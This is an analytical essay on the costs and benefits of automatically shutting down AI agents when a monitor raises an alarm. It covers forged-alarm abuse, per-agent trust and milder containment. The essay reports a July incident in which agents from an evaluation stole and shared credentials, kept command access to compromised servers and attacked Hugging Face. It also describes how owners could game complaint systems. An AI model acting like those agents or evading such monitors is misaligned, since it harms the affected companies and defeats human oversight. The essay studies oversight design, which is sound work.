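Whether to stop an agent before checking the alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the harm averted by stopping a guilty agent at once instead of after a review. Let C be the cost of stopping an innocent one at once. If a share p of the alarms is true, the average gain per alarm from stopping first is

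pH − (1 − p)C.

Automatic shutdown does more good than harm when the share of alarms that are true is greater than C ÷ (H + C), where H is the harm averted by stopping a rogue agent and C is the harm caused by stopping an innocent one. If H is twice C, more than a third of the alarms must be true. If H is ten times C, more than one in eleven must be.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 alarms are true, and that someone adds forged ones. If H = 2C, the 90 true alarms avert 180C of harm, and it takes 180 false alarms to cancel that gain. Ten of the original 100 alarms were already false, so 170 forged ones are enough. If H = 10C, the true alarms avert 900C, and it takes 890 forged alarms to cancel the gain.

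| Harm averted by stopping a guilty agent at once (H) | Share of alarms that must be true | Forged alarms that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| C ÷ 10 | 91% | None needed, since checking first is already better |
| C | 50% | 80 |
| 2C | 33% | 170 |
| 10C | 9% | 890 |

By these numbers, stopping first is better, even under heavy abuse, if a rogue agent can do much more harm than a mistaken pause. But this result depends on the assumptions that all guilty agents do equal harm, that all mistaken pauses do equal harm, and that the review eventually reaches the right answer. It also depends on the operator being unable to tell in advance which alarms are more likely to be true, and on forged alarms not making real ones harder to find.

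The last assumption is doubtful. If the staff needed half an hour to check each alarm, 990 alarms would take one team 495 hours, or nearly three weeks of work around the clock. Innocent agents at the end of the queue would be offline for most of that time, so C would grow with every forged alarm. The limit of 890 is probably much too high for a small team.

C also depends on how long it takes to restart an agent after the review clears it. Suppose a whole attack like the one in July would do harm worth 10C, spread evenly over 13 hours, and a review takes half an hour. Stopping the agent before the review instead of after it then prevents only 1/26 of the harm, or about 0.38C. If the review is quick but restarting the agent takes days, an innocent operator still loses the full C. When 90 of 100 alarms are true, stopping first still prevents more harm than it causes, but 25 forged alarms would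 cancel the gain, compared with 890 before.

This example may underestimate the harm of waiting, because an agent can do the worst damage in the first minute. It can copy a password in less than a second, and if it needs that password to do anything else, the first half hour could matter more than the next twelve hours. The operator of a power station would set H much higher than the operator of an agent that books restaurants.

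A good average result can also hide a large loss for a chosen target. Suppose H = 10C and a competitor sends 400 forged alarms about one company's agent. Stopping first still produces an overall gain of 490C, because acting on the 90 true alarms averts 900C of harm and acting on the 410 false ones costs 410C. But the company would lose 400C and might gain nothing from the harm averted elsewhere.

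The share of true alarms is zero for that company's agent. The operator of the shutdown system could calculate this share separately for each agent or each source of complaints. After 20 false alarms about the same agent, the operator would have good reason to check the next one before shutting the agent down.

A guilty agent's owner could exploit this by sending a series of easily disproved complaints about his own agent, then letting it attack once the staff had stopped taking complaints about it seriously. The operator would do better to respond to a doubtful alarm with a milder measure, such as blocking the agent from contacting new systems while letting it continue its ordinary work. If this prevented most of the harm and barely disrupted an innocent agent, it would be better than ignoring the alarm or shutting the agent down.

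### The case for automatic defence and the case against it

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the United States to develop AI systems that detect attacks and respond "before humans even know something is wrong". He calls this a digital immune system. Banks already use software that flags suspicious payments within milliseconds, and Nouri thinks similar systems could protect power grids or stop an automated laboratory from making a dangerous piece of DNA. The agents in July took so many actions over a weekend that a person would have struggled to approve each one.

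Supporters can also argue that waiting may make an agent impossible to stop. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has already gained control of significant resources. In July the agents obtained credentials, shared them and built ways to keep sending commands to servers they had compromised. Pausing one agent in a sandbox is easier than finding everything it has left behind elsewhere. An operator can also restart an agent it paused by mistake, but Hugging Face can't take back a file that an attacker has copied.

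This is a strong argument for stopping an agent in a test environment, where a mistaken pause does little harm. It is less convincing when other people depend on the agent. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment usually inconveniences one customer, who can phone the bank, but a company that wrongly shuts down the agent answering a hospital's calls could harm patients who have never heard of the agent.

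The comparison with an immune system is also awkward because immune systems cause allergies. The "allergy attack" of 2006 turned an automatic defence against its own network. Nouri says that automatic defences must resist tampering but doesn't discuss what happens when they respond to a false alarm.

An attacker could also trigger an automatic shutdown to disable a security agent just before breaking in, which would make the attack easier. Hugging Face relied on AI agents to investigate the breach, and those agents had to handle real attack commands and stolen credentials. A monitor might reasonably flag this activity as suspicious.

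The developer must also decide how much to stop. OpenAI blocked the whole ExploitGym evaluation on 20 July. It says that workloads using the model family behind the attack had stopped by 23 July, and that it ended all training and use of the main model and models derived from it on 25 July. This was a sensible precaution for internal research. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were all among the 1,200 on the message board, about 500 had posted there without joining the attack, but OpenAI had no need to keep them running. A company with thousands of customers using the same model would face a harder choice, because shutting down the whole family would stop their agents too.

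Critics of automatic shutdown can support stopping agents quickly and still reasonably ask for the smallest measure that would prevent the harm, with a quick way to undo it. MuleSoft's product already lets an operator stop a single session instead of the whole company account. Withdrawing one credential could be enough when an agent has started contacting the wrong server, while an agent that is copying itself to other computers may require a full shutdown.

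OpenAI plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. Its published plan gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alarm is false, but it doesn't say how quickly they must restart an agent once they know the alarm was false. OpenAI can decide how long to wait when the agent is running its own experiments, but a customer whose agent answers phones or processes orders would need a restart deadline and someone to call.
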